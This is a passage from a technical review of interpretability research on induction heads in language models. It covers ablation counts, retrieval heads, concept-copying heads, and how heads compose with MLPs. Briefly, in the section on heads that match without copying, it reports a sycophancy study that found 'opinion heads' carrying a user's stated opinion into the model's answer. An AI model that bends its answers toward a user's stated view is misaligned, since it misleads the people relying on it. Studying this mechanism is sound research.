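Another approach is to count the heads a model needs to do the task. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, used random sequences in which a pair of tokens appears once and the first token of the pair returns at the end. He removed heads one at a time until the model had lost 80% of its ability to predict the second token. This took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B (5.7% of all its heads) and 28 in Pythia-6.9B (2.7%), which fits the idea that the number of strong induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads.

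Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, needed only two to six removals. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. But he also writes that ablating one shared set disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set, so six removals could disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. The experiment doesn't establish that Qwen2.5 has fewer induction heads.

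### Heads that match without copying

Some heads attend to the same token an induction head would, but don't copy it. The sycophancy study identified "opinion heads", which carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt before the model answers. In Mistral, five of the top 20 opinion heads are also in the top 5% for prefix matching, compared with one expected by chance. In Gemma, three of the top 20 are. None is in the top 5% for copying.

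This is probably because these heads write a reference to the answer the user prefers, which later heads use to look up the answer itself. When the researchers transplanted an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original question's answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting the output of a later, answer-retrieving head did. Such a reference would have little effect in a prompt that doesn't contain the answer.

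Olsson and colleagues report that their models with more than 16 layers also contain a small number of heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, such a head would attend to "Dursley" at the next "Mrs" and make it less likely, whereas an induction head would make it more likely. Researchers who choose heads to ablate by prefix matching alone may include some of these heads. That could hide part of the damage from removing induction heads, because removing a head that suppresses "Dursley" helps the model repeat it.

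The paper leaves their purpose as an open question, and copy suppression is one possible answer. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises work by McDougall and colleagues on a head that makes the model less likely to predict a token already present in the context. If such a head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict, it would get a high prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens without comparing any prefixes itself. Induction heads in earlier layers will already have raised the logit of the correct next token, so the suppressing head would attend to that token's earlier copy, which is also where an induction head attends.

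*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) mixed synthetic snippets into the training text of small models, including one set intended to discourage induction. None of the mixtures produced meaningful anti-induction heads. With snippets that encourage induction, the number of ordinary induction heads rose from three to five as the snippets' initial share of the mix went from 25% to 50%, then fell to two at 100%.

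Heads can also copy without matching. Even one-layer models have basic copying heads, which raise the logit of whatever token they attend to but can't carry out the induction rule.

### Duplicate-token heads and retrieval heads

A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token. That is one position before the token an induction head attends to, so an off-by-one error in the scoring code is enough to confuse the two.

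A model's predictions can show a similar difference. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. Among words from the list, the base version of Mistral-7B gave the highest probability to the repeated word itself, while the instruction-tuned version favoured the word that had followed it in the list. The experiment measured only the whole model's predictions, so it doesn't show that duplicate-token heads caused the base version's preference.

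Retrieval heads find information in long texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asking the model a question about it. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is in the needle and holds the same token the model is writing. With $k$ for the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ for the set that head $h$ gets credit for, the score is:

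$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In every model, from 6 billion to 34 billion parameters, about 3% to 6% of heads passed, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The similarity to the 3% figure for Llama-3-8B is a coincidence of where the cut-offs were set, because the two scores measure different things. A retrieval score counts how often a head's strongest attention lands on the right token, while a prefix-matching score averages how much attention the head gives the right token.

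The same head can count as both an induction head and a retrieval head. In one needle-in-a-haystack test, the needle is a sentence that recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. Once the model has written "eating a", an induction head can match "a" with the "a" in the needle and attend to "sandwich", which counts toward its retrieval score. But it can't start the answer this way unless the last token of the prompt also comes just before the answer in the needle. Otherwise, finding the needle from a question about it requires matching on something other than the current token.

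Removing the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while removing random heads had much less effect. The definition of a retrieval head doesn't include a test of what the head writes, so a head gets credit for attending to the token the model produces even if another head caused the model to produce it.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead scores heads by their contribution to the logits, and finds the top-scoring ones concentrated in late layers of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Wu and colleagues' score also picks out heads in early and middle layers of these models. The choice of criterion therefore affects where retrieval heads seem to be, as well as how many induction heads a model seems to have.

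### Speech and text heads in one model

SpiritLM, which reads both text and speech, is a further-trained version of Llama-2-7B. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* examines whether the same heads match prefixes in text and in speech. Its prompts contain written sentences paired with spoken versions, followed by a new written sentence for the model to speak.

The researchers computed prefix-matching scores on these prompts, separately for speech and text tokens. The 50 highest-scoring heads for speech and the 50 for text had 25 heads in common. Two random lists of 50 from 1,024 heads would share two or three. Many heads therefore match prefixes in both kinds of input, while the other 25 on each list appear more specialised.

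The researchers then set the outputs of different groups to zero and measured how accurately the model spoke the new sentence.

| Heads removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 50 for speech | Large drop |
| Top 50 for text | Large drop |
| 25 on the speech list only | About as large a drop |
| 25 on the text list only | Smaller drop |
| 50 random heads from outside the other groups | Small drop |
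| 50 that attend most to non-matching tokens | Slight improvement |

Matching on speech seems to matter more than matching on text for this task, which makes sense because the model has to produce speech. Matching on text might matter more in a task with written output. The heads may also be less specialised than the equal split suggests, since a head ranked 50th for speech and 51st for text counts as speech-only.

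The study didn't test these heads for copying, and its random heads could come from any layer. If the matching heads are in layers that matter for other reasons, removing them would do more damage than removing random heads, even if matching played no part. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* uses a stricter comparison, with random heads from the same layers. It also blocks only the heads' attention to speech, so they can still do everything else.

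Heads in the original Llama-2-7B generally had higher prefix-matching scores on random text tokens than heads in SpiritLM. Training on speech may have weakened induction on text, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

### Newer architectures and the largest model

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. This leaves the attention heads in place, so there is no obvious reason for it to change the number or position of induction heads. The available evidence concerns retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model probably derived from Mistral-7B, has nearly the same retrieval heads as Mistral-7B. The correlation between the two models' scores was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated families. Because Mixtral probably inherited its heads, this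 result is only weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch.

Changes to the attention mechanism may matter more. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studies a model with multi-head latent attention, which computes the keys and values in each layer from one compressed vector. Five of the model's 192 heads met the paper's criterion for induction, all in layer 12. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that sharing the compressed vector causes induction heads to form in the same layer, but five heads in one model are weak evidence for this. The researchers also scored the heads on children's stories instead of random tokens, so familiar phrases could have influenced where the heads attended.

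Hybrid models replace some of their ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in these models the linear layers help build the query and the ordinary attention layers perform the lookup. Counting induction heads only in the ordinary layers would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

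Llama3-70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, appears to be the largest model with published prefix-matching scores for individual heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared each head's score with its importance for continuing abstract patterns such as ABA, where the tokens change from one example to the next. The heads that continued the abstract patterns were in intermediate layers and were distinct from the standard induction heads.

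## How induction heads work with earlier heads and MLP layers in large models

Matching and copying scores don't show whether an induction head in a large model relies on a previous-token head, as the two-layer mechanism requires. Other methods can reveal more, but they have worked better for studying the match between the previous-token head's record and the current token than for tracing a particular induction head to a particular previous-token head.

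### The standard set by small models

The two-layer mechanism does not fully explain induction heads, even in simple models. Redwood Research's replication, printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, used models with no MLPs and often just one previous-token head and one induction head. Simple matching rules still left about a quarter of the induction head's benefit unexplained.

In the replication, the previous-token head's OV matrix copies the previous token's identity into a new subspace, a separate set of directions in the residual stream. The induction head's QK matrix then maps that identity back to the usual token embedding so that it can be compared with the current token. This K-composition dominates the induction head's QK circuit.

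Path patching is a stricter test of how components are connected, because it changes only what one component receives from another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses it to test three claims about the mechanism: an induction head's values depend only on the token at the attended position, its queries only on the current token, and its keys only on the previous-token head. A claim scores 100% if the model's loss stays the same on every example when only the paths included in the claim carry the real input. It scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that induction heads don't matter. Tests of this kind on induction heads in models with over a billion parameters are hard to find, so the evidence at that scale is less direct.

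### Why MLP layers block the weight analysis

In an attention-only model, researchers can compute the matrix $W$, which shows whether an induction head favours identical tokens, because the steps it combines are all linear. An MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A linear function of a sum equals the sum of its values on the parts, so each part's contribution can be followed through it. With $\sigma$ this fails. Take the common choice that sets negative numbers to zero. Inputs of 1 and −1 give 1 and 0 separately, but together they cancel and give 0. There is no unique way to say how much of an MLP's output comes from the token and how much from everything else at that position.

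The problem affects both the query and the key. An induction head in layer 15 reads a residual stream that more than a dozen MLP layers have already written to, and $W$ includes none of their output. Even the first MLP layer adds a lot of information about the token, in effect rewriting its embedding. If the induction head compares these rewritten embeddings, $W$ could look unremarkable even though the head matches tokens perfectly.

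A partial workaround is to run every token in the vocabulary through the first MLP layer and use the results in place of the embeddings. This is accurate only if the first layer's output depends little on the surrounding text, and it doesn't account for the MLPs in later layers.

### Removing previous-token heads

If induction heads rely on previous-token heads, ablating the previous-token heads should stop induction. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested this on three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the 2,000 test sequences was 256 tokens long and contained a random pair of tokens once. The first token of the pair appeared again at the end, and the model had to predict the second.

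Ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B cut accuracy from 4.05% to zero. Ablating nine in OLMo 1B cut it from 1.00% to zero, and OLMoE's accuracy fell from 4.80% to nearly zero. These results fit the two-layer mechanism, but they are weaker than they look:

- The baselines are very low. OLMo 1B went from 20 correct answers in 2,000 to none, and removing random heads raised its accuracy to 2.20%.
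- In OLMoE, removing random heads also reduced accuracy.
- The random-head results for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are identical to those from a separate experiment that removed three induction heads. The control seems to have been carried over, although the previous-token ablation removed more heads, from different layers.
- Many previous-token heads are in the first few layers, and much of the network may depend on them. Accuracy could collapse because the model as a whole is damaged.

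The threshold for a previous-token head is also fairly loose. Xu requires attention to the preceding token to be at least 100 times a baseline for other positions. The formula as printed can't give a score above about 255 for a 256-token sequence, yet some heads score in the millions, so the baseline is probably the average attention on the other positions. If so, a head could pass with about 28% of its attention on the preceding token.

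The order of the layers rules out some possible connections. In OLMo 1B, two induction heads in layers 2 and 4 account for almost all of the model's accuracy on this test. The strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, so its output can't reach either of them. If these induction heads use the two-layer mechanism, they must rely on weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 to 3.

### A match in the weights of ten models

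Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked for the connection in the weights of ten models, from GPT-2 to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They ranked heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, then multiplied an induction head's QK matrix by a previous-token head's OV matrix:

$$M = W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{mean of } M\text{'s diagonal} - \text{mean of all of } M}{\text{standard deviation of all of } M}$$

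If $M$ is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, the induction head's attention score is highest at positions where the preceding token's vector resembles the current token's vector, as the two-layer mechanism requires. $M$ leaves out the embedding matrix, so the test can apply even if the heads don't compare raw embeddings. However, the test requires the two vectors to be in a similar format, and it leaves out any changes that MLPs between the two heads make to the information the earlier head writes about the preceding token.

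Pairs of top-ranked heads scored much higher than random pairs. For the later experiments, Song and colleagues kept heads from pairs with $z$ of at least 2.3. If the entries of $M$ were independent random numbers, a matrix 4,096 wide would almost always score between −0.05 and 0.05.

They then edited the models and tested how well they continued repeated random text. Swapping QK matrices among the induction heads reduced the probability of the correct token only mildly, while replacing them with QK matrices from other heads reduced it a lot. Swapping and replacing the previous-token heads' OV matrices had the same effects. The heads therefore seem to share a format for the record of the preceding token, so that one previous-token head can serve many induction heads.

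This shared format takes up little of the residual stream. Song and colleagues estimated it from the induction heads' QK matrices, using about 5% of the dimensions in most models. They then edited a quarter of each model's heads so that the keys could use only this subspace, which caused a mild loss of accuracy. Blocking the subspace caused a large loss. The large loss partly follows from how the subspace was chosen, since it consists of the directions these QK matrices use most. The mild loss is more informative because it shows that the rest of the residual stream adds little to the match. Low-dimensional matching may also be common in other heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits query-key space into interpretable parts with few dimensions and traces high attention scores to alignment within them.

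The positions of the selected heads provide some further evidence. Four of the ten models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Layers with selected induction heads | Layers with selected previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 12, 18 | 11, 17 |
| OLMo-7B | 2, 15, 24, 26, 27 | 1, 14, 23, 24, 25, 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6, 7, 8, 11 | 5, 6, 10, 15 |

Across all ten models, 63 of the 89 selected induction heads have a selected previous-token head in the layer immediately before. One would expect this if large models contained many copies of the two-layer circuit at different depths. But the selection favoured well-matched pairs, and neighbouring layers may match better simply because their formats are more alike.

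Falcon-7B's ten selected induction heads are all in layer 5, probably because all the heads in a layer of this model share one set of keys. Once those keys contain a previous-token head's information about the preceding token, every head in the layer can use it.

A match in the weights doesn't prove that two heads work together. The selected previous-token head in layer 15 of Llama 2 7B comes after all the selected induction heads, so it can't provide input to any of them. The calculation also leaves out layer normalisation and the rotation that many models use to encode distance. Song and colleagues found that including the rotation made little difference, but they checked this only in a small model.

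GPT-2 may use more than one kind of induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of the position-based circuit, in which an earlier head changes the induction head's query, but GPT-2's heads also show the weight match that the two-layer mechanism predicts.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

Another approach starts with what a model represents on a particular prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using sparse autoencoders, trained dictionaries that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few interpretable directions, called features. Suppose the vector at the current position is a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the vector at an earlier position is a sum of features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Before the softmax, the attention score is then

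$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and for what the features miss}$$

Each term in the double sum is the amount one pair of features adds to the score. The calculation starts from the outputs of the MLPs that produced the features, so it no longer has to account for how the MLPs computed them.

One prompt mentioned visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The induction heads' scores had two strong sources. A "Mary" feature at the current position matched a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", just as the two-layer mechanism predicts. Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles matched the same feature at "Sue". The table shows the pattern with invented numbers:

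| Feature at the current position | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Most of the score comes from the two like-with-like pairs. The heads also tend to attend to names, whatever the current token is. An exact-match rule therefore only partly determines where they attend, which may be one reason simple rules recover only part of an induction head's benefit.

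Kamath and colleagues ran a causal test on a shorter prompt about an "Aunt Sally", where the model predicts "Sally" at the second "Aunt". They suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, suppressing the features in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, so other heads normally compensate.

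They also found the preceding step, in which a feature at "Sally" meaning "the last token was Aunt" gets its input from "Aunt", mostly through one small group of heads. These heads act as previous-token heads, but they don't seem to attend to the preceding token purely because of its position. Much of their attention score comes from a first name at the current position matching a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr", at the earlier one. A head that relied only on this match would not work on random tokens. However, the analysis left out position, so these heads may also favour the preceding token whatever it is.

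This is the most direct evidence that a large deployed model contains the parts of the two-layer mechanism, as well as broader matching. The evidence comes from a few prompts. The method explains attention scores rather than the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at every other position.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied the output of an induction head in the same model. When a word rhymes with an earlier one, the head attends from it to the line break after the earlier word. Its QK circuit matches sounds instead of tokens, but its OV circuit copies literally, turning "the current token is a line break" into "say a line break".

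They also traced K-composition between two specific heads, although the later one isn't an induction head. In a text about Zambia, the earlier head attended from an unrelated "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote Zambia features at the "a". The later head read those features when it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the later head's attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The same approach could link particular previous-token heads to particular induction heads.

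### What MLPs add before and after the head

MLPs may build the representations that an induction head later compares. A feature such as "name of an aunt or uncle" combines several pieces of information, and MLPs are a likely place for that to happen. Fittschen and colleagues found that zeroing the first MLP layer disabled both a previous-token head and an induction head, which fits this idea. But the first MLP affects almost everything that follows, so removing it would probably also disable many heads that have nothing to do with induction. Kamath and colleagues' method can't settle the question either, because its estimates of what passes through MLPs may hold only for the prompt being studied.

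Later MLP layers may help turn an induction head's output into a prediction, though literal copying doesn't seem to require this. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, one head in layer 21 of 40 has a copying score of 0.89, which measures only its direct effect on the logits. Another, in layer 7, has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20, and the researchers suspect that later layers process its output further. Some MLP neurons respond specifically to repeated text, though this alone doesn't show that they use an induction head's output.

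*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) directly compared heads and MLPs in eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The strongest induction head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Saldaña Ulloa set that head's output to zero, measured the loss of in-context copying, and compared it with the loss from removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

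Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, it lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Copying in these models therefore depends on more than attention. But the experiment doesn't show that the MLP matters more to induction than the heads do, because it compares one head with a whole MLP layer, which in Pythia-70M has about 16 times as many parameters. Other induction heads can also make up for the loss of one, while the model may have nothing similar to replace the MLP.

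Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can shift an MLP's input enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Conversely, an MLP may use two heads but work reasonably well with either one alone, so removing one would not reveal that head's importance.

The architecture also limits what we can conclude from the Pythia results. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP in a layer read the same input and run in parallel. The MLP therefore can't build the query or key for an induction head in its own layer, and it can't process that head's output. The damage in Pythia-70M must come from the MLP's effect on later layers or directly on the logits. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP runs after the heads in its layer, so it could process their output but couldn't prepare their input. To test whether MLPs help an induction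 head make its match, researchers would need to remove the MLPs in earlier layers and check whether the head still attends to the right token.

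## Heads that match meaning instead of exact tokens

An induction head continues the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B]. A head that does fuzzy matching continues [A\*][B\*] … [A] with [B], where A\* and B\* need only resemble A and B. The heads that completed "Aunt Mary" in Claude 3.5 Haiku did some fuzzy matching, because part of their attention came from matching one aunt's or uncle's name with another.

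Either the QK circuit or the OV circuit of a head can work with similar tokens instead of identical ones. The QK circuit can match the current token with a similar one while the OV circuit copies exactly, as in the head that matched rhymes and copied line breaks. The OV circuit can also write something related to the attended token instead of copying it. Redwood Research saw a little of this even in two-layer models, where the induction head's OV circuit also favoured tokens similar in meaning to the attended one.

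### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues illustrate the idea with three heads from their 40-layer model. They classify all three as induction heads because of how the heads behave on repeated random tokens.

| Head | Behaviour on other text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Repeats names and phrases from a Harry Potter passage | 0.75 | 0.89 |
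| Translation | Attends to the next word's counterpart in another language | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | Attends to earlier examples of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

One test of the translation head uses a sentence about a large temple, written in English, then French, then German. After the French "grand", the next word is "temple", so the head should attend to the English "temple". Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in order, but jumps where the languages' word order differs. Attending to the right word doesn't always directly raise the logit of its translation, which is consistent with the head's low copying score.

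The pattern-matching head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The label is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples with the same label. If the categories are equally common, spreading attention evenly over the earlier examples would give 25%. Matching only the first word's category would give 50%, so the head seems to use both words at least some of the time. At "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" contains the same word "bird". Although the head matches examples by category, it still copies a literal digit from them.

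The paper gives this head's layer as 8 in its table but 26 in its text, so the example can't show how deep in the network such matching happens.

Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, but say they make a broad role for induction heads plausible. They selected three of the 1,600 heads in one model and showed what each does on a few kinds of text. The examples establish that a single head can both copy random tokens and match more abstractly, but not how many heads do this or whether the model would translate worse without the translation head.

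Perhaps the same head does both because it runs a general algorithm of which literal copying is a special case, just as copying English is a trivial translation from English to English. Alternatively, the head may always compare whatever earlier layers give it. It would then match across languages when those layers represent "temple" similarly in French and English, and match only identical tokens when they provide just the token's identity. The second explanation better fits the "Aunt Mary" heads, which matched both the exact name and its category.

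*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) attributes less than 2% of a 7-billion-parameter model's attention on ordinary prose to exact one-token matching. A position that follows a two-token match gets more than twice the attention of one that follows a one-token match. Even without a longer repeat to match, the heads that the paper studies prefer one earlier occurrence over the others, based on content beyond the most recent tokens. Much of what these heads do is therefore neither exact one-token induction nor matching by meaning alone.

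### Copying a whole word at once

A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a phrase may take three tokens in French and two in English, with no token-by-token correspondence to follow. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concept induction heads. They reasoned that a head that copies a whole word should help the model predict the word's second token before the model has reached the first.

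Their test extends the patching experiment they used to score literal copying. Take "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. The clean prompt contains random tokens ending in "bar", followed by "waxwing". After a line break come the same random tokens, again ending in "bar", and then "w". The model should now predict "ax".
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but different random tokens replace everything before the line break. "Waxwing" no longer appears, so the model has no particular reason to predict "ax".
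3. The researchers run the corrupted prompt and replace one head's output at the second-half "bar" with its output from the clean prompt.
4. At the next position, "w", they measure how much the probability of "ax" has risen.

A head that copied only the next token would transfer "w", which is already in the prompt. To help with "ax", the head has to pass on something about the rest of the word. With $c_2$ for the second token of the word and $x_n$ for the random token just before it, the score is

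$$\text{concept copying} = P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with the head's clean output at } x_n) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})$$

averaged over 1,024 names and other terms from a dataset of factual statements.

A head could also pass this test by copying a list of the next few tokens, whatever they were. Feucht and colleagues checked this by replacing the names with random tokens. Some heads did raise the probability of the second random token, but in all four models the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. The effects are small in absolute terms. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14, scores 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, though this is roughly ten times the second-highest score. The score is useful for ranking heads, but it doesn't show much about how much one head contributes to copying.

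The four models were Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Concept heads tended to be in early-middle layers, while token induction heads, which copy the next token verbatim, were more scattered and more often in late layers. The top four concept heads in OLMo-2-7b, for example, are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17 of 32.

The test itself probably accounts for part of this difference. The researchers change a head's output at "bar" and measure the prediction at "w", so a later layer has to move the information from one position to the other. A head in the last layer must therefore score exactly zero, and heads near the end have few later layers that could move their output. The token-copying test measures the prediction at the position where the head writes, so it doesn't penalise late heads for this.

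### Attention to the end of the word

Concept heads also attend to different positions than token heads. Suppose a model is repeating a text that contains "the windowpane", with "windowpane" split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When the model reaches "the" in the repeat, token heads attend to "window" in the first copy, while concept heads attend to "ane". Information about the whole word is more likely to be at "ane" because it is the first position that can attend to all three tokens.

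Feucht and colleagues measured this with a last-token matching score, the average attention from the random token before a repeated word to the end of that word's earlier occurrence. As in their other attention scores, they weighted attention by the length of the value vectors. The last-token matching score correlated significantly with the concept-copying score in all four models. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation was 0.44, so one score accounts for only about 19% of the variance in the other. The corresponding pair of token scores correlated at 0.63 in that model.

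The two-layer mechanism doesn't explain this attention pattern. A previous-token head records "the" at "window", but at "ane" it records "p". To attend from "the" to "ane", a concept head needs information that "the" came before the whole word. Some earlier component could carry this information across several tokens, but the copying and attention scores don't identify it.

Few heads do well at both kinds of copying. Token-copying and concept-copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Exceptions include head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7b, which ranks third for token copying but also attends strongly to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word.

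### Removing each kind of head

To find out what each kind of head contributes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with the tenth entry missing. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. In one version, the entries were random tokens that the model had to copy. The researchers ablated the top heads in each ranking by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary documents, then checked whether the model still predicted the first token of the missing entry.

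In Llama-2-7b, ablating token heads destroyed copying of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Ablating concept heads had the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty can't explain it, because the harder task would have suffered more from both ablations. Copying ordinary English words survived either ablation, presumably because both kinds of head can do it.

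The separation was less clean in other models.

| Model | Training tokens | Ablating token heads | Ablating concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Breaks nonsense copying only | Damages translation, synonyms and antonyms |
| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | Similar, but capitalisation seems to use both kinds of head | Similar |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Similar | Also damages nonsense copying |
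| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms | Damages these tasks much more than literal ones |

Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They suggest that the two kinds of copying may not be fully separate in a model trained on so little text, which fits their observation that some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b start out as token heads. But Pythia also differs from the other models in its architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

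Word length in tokens also explains some of the separation between concept heads and token heads. When every French word was a single token, ablating concept heads in Llama-2-7b damaged translation less. Token heads may be able to help with meaning when a whole word is one token.

These results are good evidence that concept heads copy meaning, but they don't show that the heads find what to copy by matching meaning, as Olsson and colleagues' translation head appears to do. Both lists are numbered, so at "10." in the second list, a head can find the right entry by matching "10." exactly. The patching test also uses an exact repeat of random tokens.

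### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase text it should have copied when its top 32 token heads, about 3% of the total, were ablated. Given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* twice, it started the third version with "I have reread my comments on his lines", where the original has "comments to his lines" and an extra clause. It kept most of the meaning and images but changed the wording and order. Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

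Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They named their "dual-route" model after a theory in psychology that people can read a word either by sounding it out or by recognising it whole.

The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because this produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. With 32 heads ablated, Pythia-6.9b kept little of the sentence's meaning, but with 16 it copied most of the sentence faithfully. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b wrote a code paraphrase that did the same thing as the original.

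A different intervention produced similar errors in another model. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on prompts that mentioned a person and then asked for the person's name. The researchers stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name but let the final position attend to it as usual. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell".

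He and colleagues conclude that copying exact tokens and extracting a concept need different computations. Some of their inexact answers are less convincing, since the answer "J. R. R. Tolkien" includes the original name, "Tolkien". They also didn't identify the heads responsible. The layers that retrieved the name were all in the second half of the network, whereas Feucht and colleagues' concept heads are mostly earlier, so the two studies may describe different components.

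### Separating a word's meaning from its language

If concept heads carry meaning, their output should be usable in any language the model knows. Feucht and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7b to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then copied the outputs of its concept heads into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the copied outputs changed the answer's meaning but not its language. This worked best with the top 80 concept heads.

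Transplanting the outputs of function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a representation of the task, can do the reverse. Moving these outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made Llama-2-7b translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The effect depends on the languages involved, since the same transplant from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not change the output language. Concept heads and FV heads also overlap. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head is also the highest-scoring FV head, by a large margin.

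Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show a similar division. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies "gaze heads", which attend to the part of an image that the model is about to describe. The researchers transplanted these heads' outputs from a prompt with a different image and a different language. In 82% of cases, the model then named the shape from the other image but still answered in the original language. Transplanting 16 other heads changed the language in 95% of cases and never changed the shape. Transplanting randomly chosen heads changed neither the shape nor the language.

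Work on translating full sentences also finds separate heads, though they may not be concept heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing five correct translations with two kinds of corrupted prompt. One kind hid the target language by using correct translations into a mixture of languages. The other hid the fact that the task was translation by using unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored individual heads' outputs to find which heads carried each kind of information.

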